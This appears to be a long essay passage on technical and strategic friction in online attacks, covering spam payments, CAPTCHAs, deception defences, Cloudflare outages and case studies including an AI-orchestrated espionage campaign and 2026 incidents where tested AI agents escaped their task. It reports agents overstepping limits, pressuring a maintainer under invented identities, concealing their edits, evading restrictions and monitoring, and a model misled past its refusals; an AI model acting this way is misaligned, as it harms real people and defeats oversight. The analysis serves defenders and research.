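The sellers created strategic friction of their own by interfering with the test purchases. They refused 247 of the 676 orders before the bank had authorised them. McCoy and colleagues believed that some refusals were deliberate attempts to keep investigators from identifying the bank and that others resulted from real payment problems, but they couldn't tell which were which. By 2016 the sellers' payment processors had built systems to block test purchases, which McCoy (2016) describes as a combination of ordinary anti-fraud software and blacklists that the processors shared with each other.

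### How CAPTCHAs stopped being enough

People can find ways past a fixed defence once enough of them want to, as they did with CAPTCHAs. Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the early 2000s, as a test that a computer could set and mark but not pass. Early versions showed distorted letters that people could read but software couldn't. Spammers wanted free email accounts in large numbers, so some wrote better software to solve the puzzles and others paid people to solve them. By 2010 solving CAPTCHAs was an established trade, and several of the *Click Trajectories* researchers had already studied it.

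Websites made the letters harder for software to read, which also made them harder for people. In 2014 Google announced that its software could read the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google introduced a checkbox that used the visitor's behaviour to decide whether a puzzle was necessary. A version from 2018 needs no puzzle and gives the site a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human. The older picture puzzles were still widely used, and in 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported software that solved every one it was tested on. They also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to judge whether a visitor was human.

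Many sites have therefore moved from testing what a visitor can do to checking the visitor's device, network address, click speed and account age. They can change how much weight each signal gets without telling anyone. A program that gets better at reading distorted letters still can't give a new account three years of ordinary purchases. Criminals can steal accounts with such a history, or buy them for more than the price of a solved puzzle.

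CAPTCHAs still stop many AI agents, as the tests on the live web showed. But machines have also passed them, so relying on them alone is risky for a site.

### AI agents at the checkout

An AI agent that shops for its owner creates a new problem for these systems because it is technically a bot, but the customer behind it may be honest and ready to pay. A shop loses that customer if it blocks all bots, but letting them all in would also admit the programs that test stolen cards.

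Payment firms have responded by trying to identify the agents they trust. In 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives a registered agent its own payment token in place of the customer's card number. In October of that year Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an approved agent attach a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a shop can check who runs it. Agents in these schemes should meet much less friction at the checkout. Shops may become more suspicious of other agents, since they would now expect an honest agent to have a signature.

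Other companies want to keep some agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. According to its complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier to the agent that August, and within a day Perplexity released an update that got around it. Perplexity replied that its agent acts for the customer, with the customer's permission. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it is Perplexity's rival as well as a defender.

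When the technical barrier failed, Amazon turned to a slower institution, the courts, as the brand owners had turned to the banks. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, and an appeals court then paused it. Even if a software update can get an agent past any technical barrier in a day, it can't get the agent past a court order. We can't judge from one dispute how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can meet determined opposition on an errand its user considers ordinary.

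### When nobody is watching

Much of this opposition depends on somebody noticing, and often nobody does. In *Defender Frictions*, another chapter of his book, Monte points out that defenders also make mistakes. They misconfigure a firewall and expose the internal network, or miss an alert and let a small breach become a very large one. The defender's technical friction then removes strategic friction that the attacker would otherwise face.

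Intrusions into company networks are the clearest example. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reports that the intrusions it investigated went undiscovered for a median of 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. An intruder who needs only an afternoon would typically finish long before anyone responded, though AI agents that monitor networks may shorten the delay.

The median delay before an intrusion is discovered is an imperfect measure of how alert defenders are. It leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true delay is probably longer. But criminals who encrypt a company's files usually announce themselves to demand a ransom, which shortens the delay without any effort by the defender. An intruder also doesn't always know he has been discovered, since the defender may prefer to watch him or waste his time.

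The spam trade also went on for years with little opposition at its weakest point, the sellers' bank accounts. Affiliate programmes had dominated the trade since at least 2005, but when Levchenko and colleagues collected their data in 2010, hardly anyone was making a concerted effort to close those accounts. Most of the defences spammers did meet were automatic. If opponents are this slow, an online plan may fail because of its own bugs before anyone opposes it.

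This objection is strong for plans that nobody minds. An agent that books a meeting room or tidies a spreadsheet has no opponent, so its failures will be the kinds researchers found in ordinary office tasks. The objection is weaker for plans to obtain money or access, because these usually belong to someone who wants to keep them. A card payment involves the cardholder, two banks, a card network and a shop, and fraud can cost several of them money. The shop's bank has to cover disputed payments if the shop disappears, so banks that accept risky shops commonly hold back 10% of those shops' revenue for three to six months, even without suspecting a particular shop.

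McCoy and colleagues found that even criminals selling pirated software screened their customers for stolen cards. In the earlier study by Levchenko and colleagues, almost half of the failed test purchases were from one group of stores. The researchers suspected that their many orders had looked like fraud to the sellers.

Opposition also tends to increase with the size of an operation. A single sale of counterfeit software is hardly worth a complaint to Visa, but a programme that sells thousands of copies gives the software company reason to pay for investigators. A small theft may meet only fixed defences, while someone who attempts it ten thousand times is much more likely to face people who respond.

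## How faults and opponents make each other worse

A failed attempt usually wastes only the time it takes to try again, but if a defender sees it, the whole operation can fail. Defenders can also disguise their work as a fault, and the systems they build to stop opponents sometimes break without any opponent involved.

### Errors that give an operation away

In the earlier plan with 50 steps, each step fails 5% of the time. With unlimited retries and no defender, the plan always succeeds eventually, provided the faults are temporary. But if each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that a defender notices it and locks the operator out for good, even a temporary fault can end the plan.

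On any attempt, the step works with probability 0.95 and leads to a lockout with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Otherwise the operator tries again with the same odds. The chance of eventually completing the step is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 0.9948

and the chance of completing all 50 is

0.9948^50 ≈ 0.77

This defender never blocks a step that would have worked. She lowers the plan's chance of success by 23 percentage points only because the operator makes mistakes. If the operator cuts the error rate to 1%, he makes about 0.5 mistakes on average instead of 2.6, and the plan succeeds about 95% of the time. Technical skill therefore reduces strategic friction as well, so a more capable agent could do better against opponents just by making fewer errors.

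The defender can cancel that gain. If she notices half of all failures instead of a tenth, the careful operator's chance of success falls to about 78%, almost the same as the careless operator's original chance. Accuracy also doesn't help when a successful step looks suspicious. A fraud team, for example, can stop a payment that the thief filled in perfectly. If each successful step had a 1% chance of giving the operation away, an operator who never made a mistake would still succeed only about 61% of the time.

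The 10% figure is invented. The real one depends partly on how often honest people make the same mistake. Employees often mistype passwords, so a defender who treated every typo as an attack would soon lock out her colleagues. Errors that honest people rarely make are better evidence of an intruder, and defenders can create opportunities for them, for example by leaving a fake password where only an intruder should find it.

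Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this by using small AI models as agents to attack a mock service that held made-up records. In 20 sessions the service leaked a genuine key, and the agent used it to export the records every time. With the leak closed, the agent failed in all 20 sessions. In another 20, Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one and cut off anyone who used it. The agent failed again and was cut off in 19 of those sessions. Closing the leak was enough to protect the records. The fake key added a penalty, because trying a worthless key would normally have wasted only one request, whereas using this one ended the agent's access.

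The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise AI models for actions that would set off security alerts. A model could make a conspicuous mistake and carry on, so tests like these may understate how much mistakes would set a model back in practice.

### Defences that look like faults

An opponent who blocks a plan outright reveals that somebody is opposing it. *Sludge for Good* (Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less obvious approach, the Sludge Strategy. The term "sludge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who use it for friction that makes it harder for people to get something that would benefit them. A typical example is a subscription that renews automatically and takes many steps to cancel.

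Dykstra and colleagues want defenders to use sludge on attackers. Most defences aim to shut an intruder out quickly. Sludge would instead keep the intruder busy for as long as possible, with little harm to the victim, so the intruder has less time to attack others.

Slowing a connection imitates technical friction most closely. Dykstra and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory test in which decoy systems delayed network traffic. The average run took 688 seconds instead of 243, and attackers succeeded less often. The experimenters thought that an attacker might blame a poor network and move on to another target. Blocking attackers reduced their success further but used up less of their time. Blocking is therefore better for a defender who knows whom to block and only wants to keep the attacker out. Delay makes more sense when the defender isn't sure whom to block or wants to waste the attacker's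 time.

Faults and opponents call for different responses, so it matters when a defender disguises her interference as a fault. If a fault is slowing the network, it makes sense to wait and try again. If a defender is slowing it, trying again gives her more to observe.

Dykstra and colleagues divide sludge into two types, deception and features that legitimate users also encounter. They list four kinds of burden that sludge places on attackers, but some of their examples burden other people too.

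| Measure | Kind | Costs to the attacker | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and login confirmations | Ordinary feature | Information, time | Every user, usually a little |
| Slowing suspicious connections | Deception | Time, psychological | Honest users whose connections are slowed too |
| Servers that nobody can alter and that exist only for one task | Deception | Information, money, time, psychological | Engineers, who may have to work differently |
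| A decoy environment | Deception | Information, time, psychological | The owner, who has to maintain it |

The classification is loose, since the paper's table lists the servers as deception but its text discusses them among the ordinary features. Dykstra and colleagues also rank measures from light to heavy. A banner warning off unauthorised users is light, and it may delay staff more than intruders, who can ignore it. Sanctions are among the heaviest, but only governments can impose them.

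A security measure can hinder attackers much more than users. For example, a company might let people log in only after they have used a badge to enter the building. This hardly affects employees on site, but it is a serious problem for an attacker abroad and for an employee who works from home. Delaying remote connections also affects both of them but not the staff on site.

There is little evidence that sludge works. Emmanuel Macron's campaign team created false email accounts and documents before the 2017 French presidential election to slow down Russian attackers. The material that later leaked included real and forged emails, but no official analysis of the effect ever came out. Dykstra and colleagues also cite a study in which two deception techniques against malware added 13–15% to the system owner's overhead, but the study did not measure the burden on the attacker.

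In a study of 130 professional red teamers, people whom organisations hire to attack their own networks, deception appeared to be effective even when participants merely believed that it might be in use. On a network thought to use deception, an ordinary outage could waste an attacker's time too, because he would have to work out whether somebody had caused it on purpose.

Some of these effects depend on the attacker being human. An AI agent may not become discouraged, though delays still use up its time and computing budget. It may have other weaknesses. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

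The same weakness affects honest agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore advises defenders to treat the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and to choose responses they can reverse, such as the 15-minute block in the tests. This was a single trial with a small model, so we can't tell from it how often better agents would make that mistake.

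Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose judging deception by how much effort it costs the attacker for each unit of the defender's resources. They also describe when an attacker should continue:

p × q × V > C

Here p is his estimate of the chance of reaching the target, q (between 0 and 1) is how genuine and useful he expects the result to be, V is what the target is worth to him, and C is the cost of the operation. Suppose he thinks he has a 20% chance of getting files worth $100,000. If he trusts the files completely, he should be willing to spend up to $20,000. If decoys make him lower q to 0.5, the limit drops to $10,000.

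Bugs in the attacker's own tools can also lower p or raise C, so a bug and a decoy together may make him give up when neither would alone. Where V is extremely high, as it may be for a government with a mission to complete, Cantelli-Forti and colleagues accept that defenders can't raise C enough to stop the operation and can only gain time and information. They have measured the defender's side of this exchange but not yet the attacker's, so we don't know how much it favours the defender in practice.

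### Defences that break on their own

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 a fault in one of its defences made many of those websites unreachable. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The defence scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. It relies on a file listing the traits its model should consider, and Cloudflare sent a new version to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries. The software that read the file normally used about 60 traits and could handle at most 200. When a file over that limit arrived, the software failed, and so did the traffic that depended on it.

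Staff at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. It did this because engineers were still updating the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Staff also suspected an attack because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside systems, happened to go down too, and because there had recently been a series of very large attacks of this kind.

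Cloudflare's engineers were confident that the file had caused the outage by 13:37 UTC, about two hours after they began investigating. They installed an older version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The timeline doesn't show how much of the delay came from suspecting an attack, since the engineers also spent time on a storage service that was failing because of the same fault.

While the bot detection was broken, it wrongly gave every request to some customers' sites a score of zero instead of returning an error, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away people as well. Cloudflare's email filter also lost access to a source of information about senders and became less accurate at detecting spam, although Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. A fault in a defence can therefore create friction for honest users while letting more spam through.

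Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, this time while responding to a threat. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. A testing tool did not work with the new settings, so they switched it off through a system that spread changes across the network within seconds. Switching it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

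Nobody attacked Cloudflare in either case, but both faults were so damaging because the changes spread quickly, and Cloudflare released them that fast partly because of attackers. By May 2026, it had begun to release most such changes gradually and to keep using an old file if a new one was unreadable. If there is no usable old file, the bot detection now lets traffic through unchecked. These precautions make outages less likely, but they may also give attackers more time before a new defence reaches every server.

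In February 2026, Cloudflare had an outage that began with a change made under the same repair programme, which was meant to replace risky manual work with automation (Cloudflare, 2026).

AI defenders can disable themselves too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one defending agent detected an attacker on a simulated network in about 20 minutes, roughly ten times as fast as another model. It then locked itself out. Partly because of this, and partly because the agent hadn't changed any passwords, the attacker did as well as if there had been no defence. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a defender whose blocking action also stopped a machine from sending security alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on the machine it had tried to protect.

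### Dividing the blame

It may not be possible to tell from a result alone whether a defence worked. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, the attacking agents tried 90 times to export records, each time to an address that didn't exist. The defence cut off three of the five attackers, but those attempts would have failed anyway. In an earlier set of three runs, the agent failed in the run without decoys and succeeded in the two with them. It had failed because it kept trying wrong addresses until its time ran out, so the decoys hadn't helped it in the other two.

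Repeated trials under different conditions reduce this problem, but they don't settle how to share out the blame. Suppose that many trials of some plan give these success rates:

| | No opponents | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| No technical friction | 100% | 50% |
| Technical friction | 80% | 20% |

Together, faults and opponents lower the figure by 80 percentage points, to 20%. If they acted independently, we would expect opponents to halve the 80% seen with faults alone, leaving 40%. The actual figure is lower, so they make each other worse.

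If we add technical friction first, success falls from 100% to 80%, and adding opponents then lowers it to 20%. Opponents account for 60 points of the drop and technical friction for 20. If we add opponents first, which is equally correct, they account for 50 points and technical friction for 30.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Dust accounts for only 10.0% if it is counted after smoking, but it would generally get a different share if it were counted first.

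In 1995 the statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed averaging each cause's share over every possible order. In the example above, this gives opponents (60 + 50) / 2 = 55 points and technical friction (20 + 30) / 2 = 25. The shares always add up to the total loss. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to financial forecasts, where the order of changes also affects the apparent effect of each one.

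Opponents do more of the damage in this example whichever order we choose, but in other cases the order changes which cause looks larger. Suppose success were 70% with technical friction alone, 65% with opponents alone and 20% with both. If we add opponents second, they account for 50 of the 80 points lost. If we add them first, they account for only 35, and technical friction becomes the main cause. Averaging the two orders attributes 42.5 points to opponents and 37.5 to technical friction, but someone who preferred to blame technical friction could do so by adding opponents first.

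The loss in the lockout calculation is harder to divide between the errors and the defender. Removing either one brings the plan to 100%, because retries make up for the errors when there is no defender, and the defender has nothing to notice when there are no errors. Together they lower the result by 23 points. Averaging assigns 11.5 points to each, but that equal split comes from the averaging rule, since neither would do any damage alone. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn that causes can also act on each other. For example, a better diet may lower blood pressure, which changes how much treating it afterwards can help. Similarly, fixing an agent's bugs leaves its opponents fewer failures to notice.

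With many barriers, the answers can differ much more. In *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, Demidont (2026) modelled a person trying to overturn an algorithm's decision, such as a refusal of credit. The person has to get past 11 barriers, and the estimated chance of passing all of them is 0.0018%. Removing the worst barrier would raise that chance by only 0.0054 percentage points. Each barrier therefore looks almost harmless when judged by the effect of removing it alone, even though together they stop nearly everyone.

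When blame is averaged over all orders, no barrier in Demidont's model gets more than 11% of it. Demidont uses these shares to divide up the loss within the model and doesn't claim that they are causal. The results also depend on people having only one attempt at each barrier. With three attempts, the part of the possible improvement that required changing all three groups of barriers at once fell from about 88% to 25%. Easy retries may therefore make causes easier to separate, while a defender who punishes failed attempts would tend to make them harder to separate again.

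Whether opponents count as a cause of a fault also depends on how we imagine a world without them. Ferguson and colleagues define removing a risk factor as imagining a population in which it had always been absent. If online attackers had never existed, Cloudflare would have had little need for a bot-detection file, and the November outage would probably not have happened in that form. If attackers had only been inactive that day, the outage would still have happened as it did.

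Anyone who claims that online friction comes "mainly" from opponents therefore needs to state what they are removing and what they are leaving in place. For someone whose plan already faces both kinds of friction, it is useful to compare the gains from removing each. In the example with the 20% success rate, removing opponents would add 60 points and removing technical friction would add 30. Researchers who run the same agents with and without a defender measure the equivalent of the 60, because the agents' own errors are present in both runs. To measure the equivalent of the 50, the effect of opponents alone, they would need agents that never make mistakes.

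## What slowed or stopped real attacks

Nobody can rerun a real attack without its defenders or without the attackers' mistakes. But investigators sometimes recover enough of the attackers' software and records to work out what the attackers wanted, what went wrong and who noticed. They have done this, to varying degrees, for three attacks that people ran in 2016 and 2017 and for three later operations in which AI agents did most of the work. This section covers the friction the attackers faced, so "opponents" here means the defenders.

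### The attack on Ukraine's grid

Around midnight on 17 December 2016, malicious software opened the circuit breakers at a transmission station north of Kyiv and blacked out part of the city. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, describes the software as the first publicly known malware built to disrupt an electric grid. Slowik, who worked for Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, linked the attack to a group that serves Russian interests. The grid operator's staff restored power after about an hour.

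The blackout lasted only an hour, even though the attackers had been in the operator's office network since at least October, and possibly since January. In 2019 Slowik reexamined the order of their actions and concluded that they had wanted to cause lasting damage. Greenberg reports in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (2019) that after the blackout, the attackers tried to disable devices that protect the station's equipment from dangerous currents. Staff hurrying to restore power could then have wrecked the equipment themselves, and the outage might have lasted for weeks or months.

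That attempt failed because a coding error made the component send its traffic to the wrong addresses. Slowik calls the component "effectively useless". The attackers had written the addresses into the program, so they couldn't have corrected them during the attack even if they had noticed. By Greenberg's account, Dragos was less certain of the cause in 2019 and thought the attackers had probably made a network configuration mistake. Either way, the friction was technical. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* adds that the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. The attack had less effect than the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, which cut power for up to six hours.

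We can't be sure that the error saved the station. Dragos inferred the attackers' intention from what they did, and describes it only as the most likely one. Even if the code had worked, backup devices might have protected the equipment. These would have worked like a fixed defence, but they aren't strictly one, because engineers install them for electrical faults, which happen with or without an attacker.

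The staff's quick response is also hard to classify. It counts as strategic friction because they reacted to the attack and undid its effect. But the attackers apparently expected that response and planned to exploit it. "It's the response that ultimately harms you," Sergio Caltagirone of Dragos told Greenberg. A reaction that the planner has foreseen can help the plan. Here the staff may have moved faster than the attackers expected, so their response may still have hindered the attack.

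The published accounts contain no sign that a defender interfered before the blackout. Slowik argues that the operator could have detected the intrusion at several earlier stages, since most of it used fairly standard methods. The attackers apparently had at least two months with little or no strategic friction, and then the most ambitious part of their plan failed because of their own mistake.

### Triton

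The attackers in the Triton case also caused much of their own trouble. In 2017 their malware reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi oil refinery. The system monitors the plant and can shut it down if it detects dangerous conditions. Greenberg counts Triton among only three known programs built to destroy physical equipment, and says it could have led to an explosion or a gas leak. Instead it shut the plant down, which exposed the intruders.

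The shutdown was probably a mistake, since someone preparing an explosion would hardly want the plant to stop first. A safety system has to stop the plant whether the cause is an intruder or a broken valve, and the refinery's staff could see that something was wrong before they knew they had an opponent. Strategic friction began when people investigated the shutdown. Like failed attempts that alert a defender, the attackers' error hurt them mostly by drawing attention to them.

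### WannaCry

The WannaCry program locked a computer's files, displayed a ransom demand and spread to other computers by itself. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, got a copy of the program that afternoon. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recounts that he saw it try to contact an unregistered internet domain, so he registered the domain. He routinely registered such domains, several thousand in the previous year, because a domain's owner can track how far an infection has spread by the infected computers that contact it.

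WannaCry locked a computer's files only if the domain did not respond. Once Hutchins owned the domain, it responded, and the program quit on each newly infected computer. He didn't find this out for hours. Early that evening an employee told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the program on a test machine and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain, ran the program again, and it locked the files.

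Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. One theory is that it was a deliberate kill switch to stop the program if it spread too far. Hutchins thought it was a botched way of detecting researchers' test environments, where every domain appears to respond. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither theory convincing, because the attackers should have known that a researcher would soon register the domain.

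Hutchins registered the domain in response to what he saw the program do, so this was strategic friction, even though he didn't expect it to stop anything. But if the attackers hadn't made their program depend on a domain that anyone could buy, registering it would only have let him count infections. His response and their design were both necessary to stop the program, as in the example where a defender locks out an operator who makes mistakes.

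Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that still had the check but used a different domain. The company registered that domain too, this time knowing what would happen, and soon saw about one connection per second.

Fixed defences would have protected the NHS from WannaCry. Every NHS organisation it infected was running Windows without the necessary update or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT, had sent critical alerts about the update in March and April. The National Audit Office adds that managing firewalls properly would have kept the program out even where the update was missing. Fixed defences presumably did stop WannaCry in many other places, but attacks that fail this way are rarely reported.

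The defenders' response also caused disruption. WannaCry locked 34 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) out of devices. Another 46 trusts that were not counted as infected reported disruption, and some of them had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, according to the government and the police, so the attackers gained nothing from much of the harm they caused there.

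### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its Claude models to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group sought intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

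Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The office agents made similar errors when they declared unfinished tasks complete, but here the errors hindered an attack because the operators had to check every result Claude claimed. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It doesn't estimate how long the checking took, and some break-ins still succeeded.

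The operators got past Claude's training to refuse such requests by misleading it about the purpose of the work. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. The bans stopped the operators from using Claude through those accounts, but may not have ended the espionage. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to victims' networks on to other teams, whose activity Anthropic could observe only if they used Claude.

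Like the banks that the spam trade relied on, Anthropic was a supplier to the attackers. Such a supplier can interrupt attacks on many victims at once without defending any of their networks. Attackers who run an AI model on their own machines don't face this opponent, though they may have to use a weaker model.

We also don't know from the published account why most of the 30 targets escaped. Firewalls may have kept the agents out, a security team may have noticed them, Claude may have missed a way in, or the group may not have finished when the bans began. Each explanation belongs in a different category, so we can't classify most of the campaign's failures.

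The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar operations by state services, criminal groups and lone individuals, including one espionage group whose agents reworked its tools whenever a security product detected them.

### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing went beyond their task and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the task was to solve a security challenge on a cyber range. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to test the models at their most capable. It counted 19 actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

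In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project to complete its challenge. It used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly confronted the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This is the clearest form of strategic friction because each side was responding to the other.

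AISI's security team noticed the agent in a different way, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. The agent was using that network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. These restrictions were a fixed defence that did not stop the agent but led it to take a more conspicuous route. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July because AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran.

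AISI's own mistakes may have contributed to the incident. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents also broke rules when their instructions were correct. A fault in the test may have brought the agents into conflict with people who would otherwise never have opposed them.

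AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that only human vigilance stopped them.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after what The Record, a computer security news site, describes as an escape from an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them.

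### Attacks that nobody hears about

All six operations became public because somebody noticed them. Nobody has a reason to report an intruder who copies a company's files without leaving a trace, or one whose software crashes before it reaches the target. But a defender who catches an intruder has evidence and often a reason to publish it, so the known failed attacks make opponents look more effective than they are.

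An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose that attackers carry out 1,000 operations, with these results:

| Outcome | Operations | Share that becomes known | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| The attackers' own faults end it | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| An opponent stops it | 100 | 90% | 90 |

In this example, opponents stopped 25% of all failed operations (100 of 400), but about 86% of the known ones (90 of 105). Known operations also make attacks look less successful than they are, because only 36% of them succeeded, compared with 60% of all operations. We can't correct for these biases in practice because nobody knows the real figures.

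The sources also choose which cases to report. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, and that they aren't typical. Security companies such as Dragos sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise serious cases.

Tests of AI agents provide some evidence of how much can go unnoticed. One alert led AISI to the first run, and it then had to review all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record. AISI is now checking earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. The Record also reports that Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations during tests in which someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July 2026, although the tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. AISI had complete records of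 what its agents did, but investigators of an ordinary break-in rarely have the attacker's records, so they may never learn about mistakes on the attacker's side. Researchers found the coding error in the grid attack because they had recovered the program.

Blackouts and ransom demands are also easy to notice, so destructive attacks are over-represented among known cases, as are attacks that defenders caught. Quiet theft is probably the most under-represented kind of attack, and it may be the kind in which opponents cause the least friction.

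### Sorting the causes

| Operation | Technical friction | Fixed defence | Strategic friction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | A mistake disabled the component that could have led to lasting damage | None known to have stopped the attack | Staff restored power, which the attackers had probably expected | Staff restored power after about an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | The malware shut the plant down, probably by mistake | None known | An investigation after the shutdown | The shutdown exposed the intruders |
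| WannaCry, 2017 | The program depended on a domain that anyone could register | Updates and firewalls, where organisations had them in place | Researchers registered the domains | The first registration stopped the original version |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude made false claims | Unknown for the targets that escaped | Anthropic investigated and banned accounts | The bans ended access to Claude, but perhaps not to the victims |
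| AISI incident, 2026 | Faulty instructions may have pushed agents beyond their task | GitHub's restrictions, which an agent got around | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's team investigated | AISI stopped the runs |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Not established | The test environment, which the agents escaped | OpenAI moved to contain the agents | Not established, since containment came a week after the attack |

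The table has no column for incidental friction because the published accounts of these six operations contain no examples of it. It is probably underreported, because an administrator may never learn that a routine update shut out an intruder.

The attackers' own errors were essential to how each of the three attacks from 2016 and 2017 failed. People who were watching did more to end the espionage campaign and the AISI incident. Six cases are too few to conclude that AI agents have made technical friction less important, and the two groups also differ in what could be observed. Anthropic and AISI could see the agents' activity from the inside, while the grid operator and the refinery had to reconstruct events from what the attackers left behind.

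## Cyber range tests with and without defenders

On a cyber range, researchers can run the same attack once with a defender and once without, which they can't do in a real break-in. They usually hide "flags" on the simulated machines and count how many the attacker collects. A flag is a short piece of text that an attacker can read only after getting far enough in. In some tests, researchers count the machines the attacker takes over.

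The results depend on how capable the attacking model is and on the network's defences. The network may have hardly any protection, good fixed defences with nobody watching, or a defender who responds during the attack. To measure strategic friction alone, researchers would keep the fixed defences the same and change only whether somebody responds. The public hacking puzzles that AISI adapted for its first tests are little help with this. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among their weaknesses.

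### Adding a defender to the same attack

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the study in which an AI defender locked itself out, contains the most direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, attacked simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines in 60-minute sessions. The researchers set up AI defenders in three ways and tried each with two models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller alias2-mini.

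| Defence | Flags taken on the small network (of 6) | Flags taken on the large network (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

The choice of defending model made almost no difference to these numbers.

A single defender achieved little because the attacker went around it. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw. The defender secured one of them within five minutes, and the attacker got in through the other. The large network had ten such servers. A defender on one of its database servers did not change the number of flags the attacker captured, because the attacker never found a way into that part of the network even when nobody was defending it. The published success rate for this defender is 33%, because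 the researchers calculated it from all 30 flags, including the ten that the attacker also missed on the undefended network.

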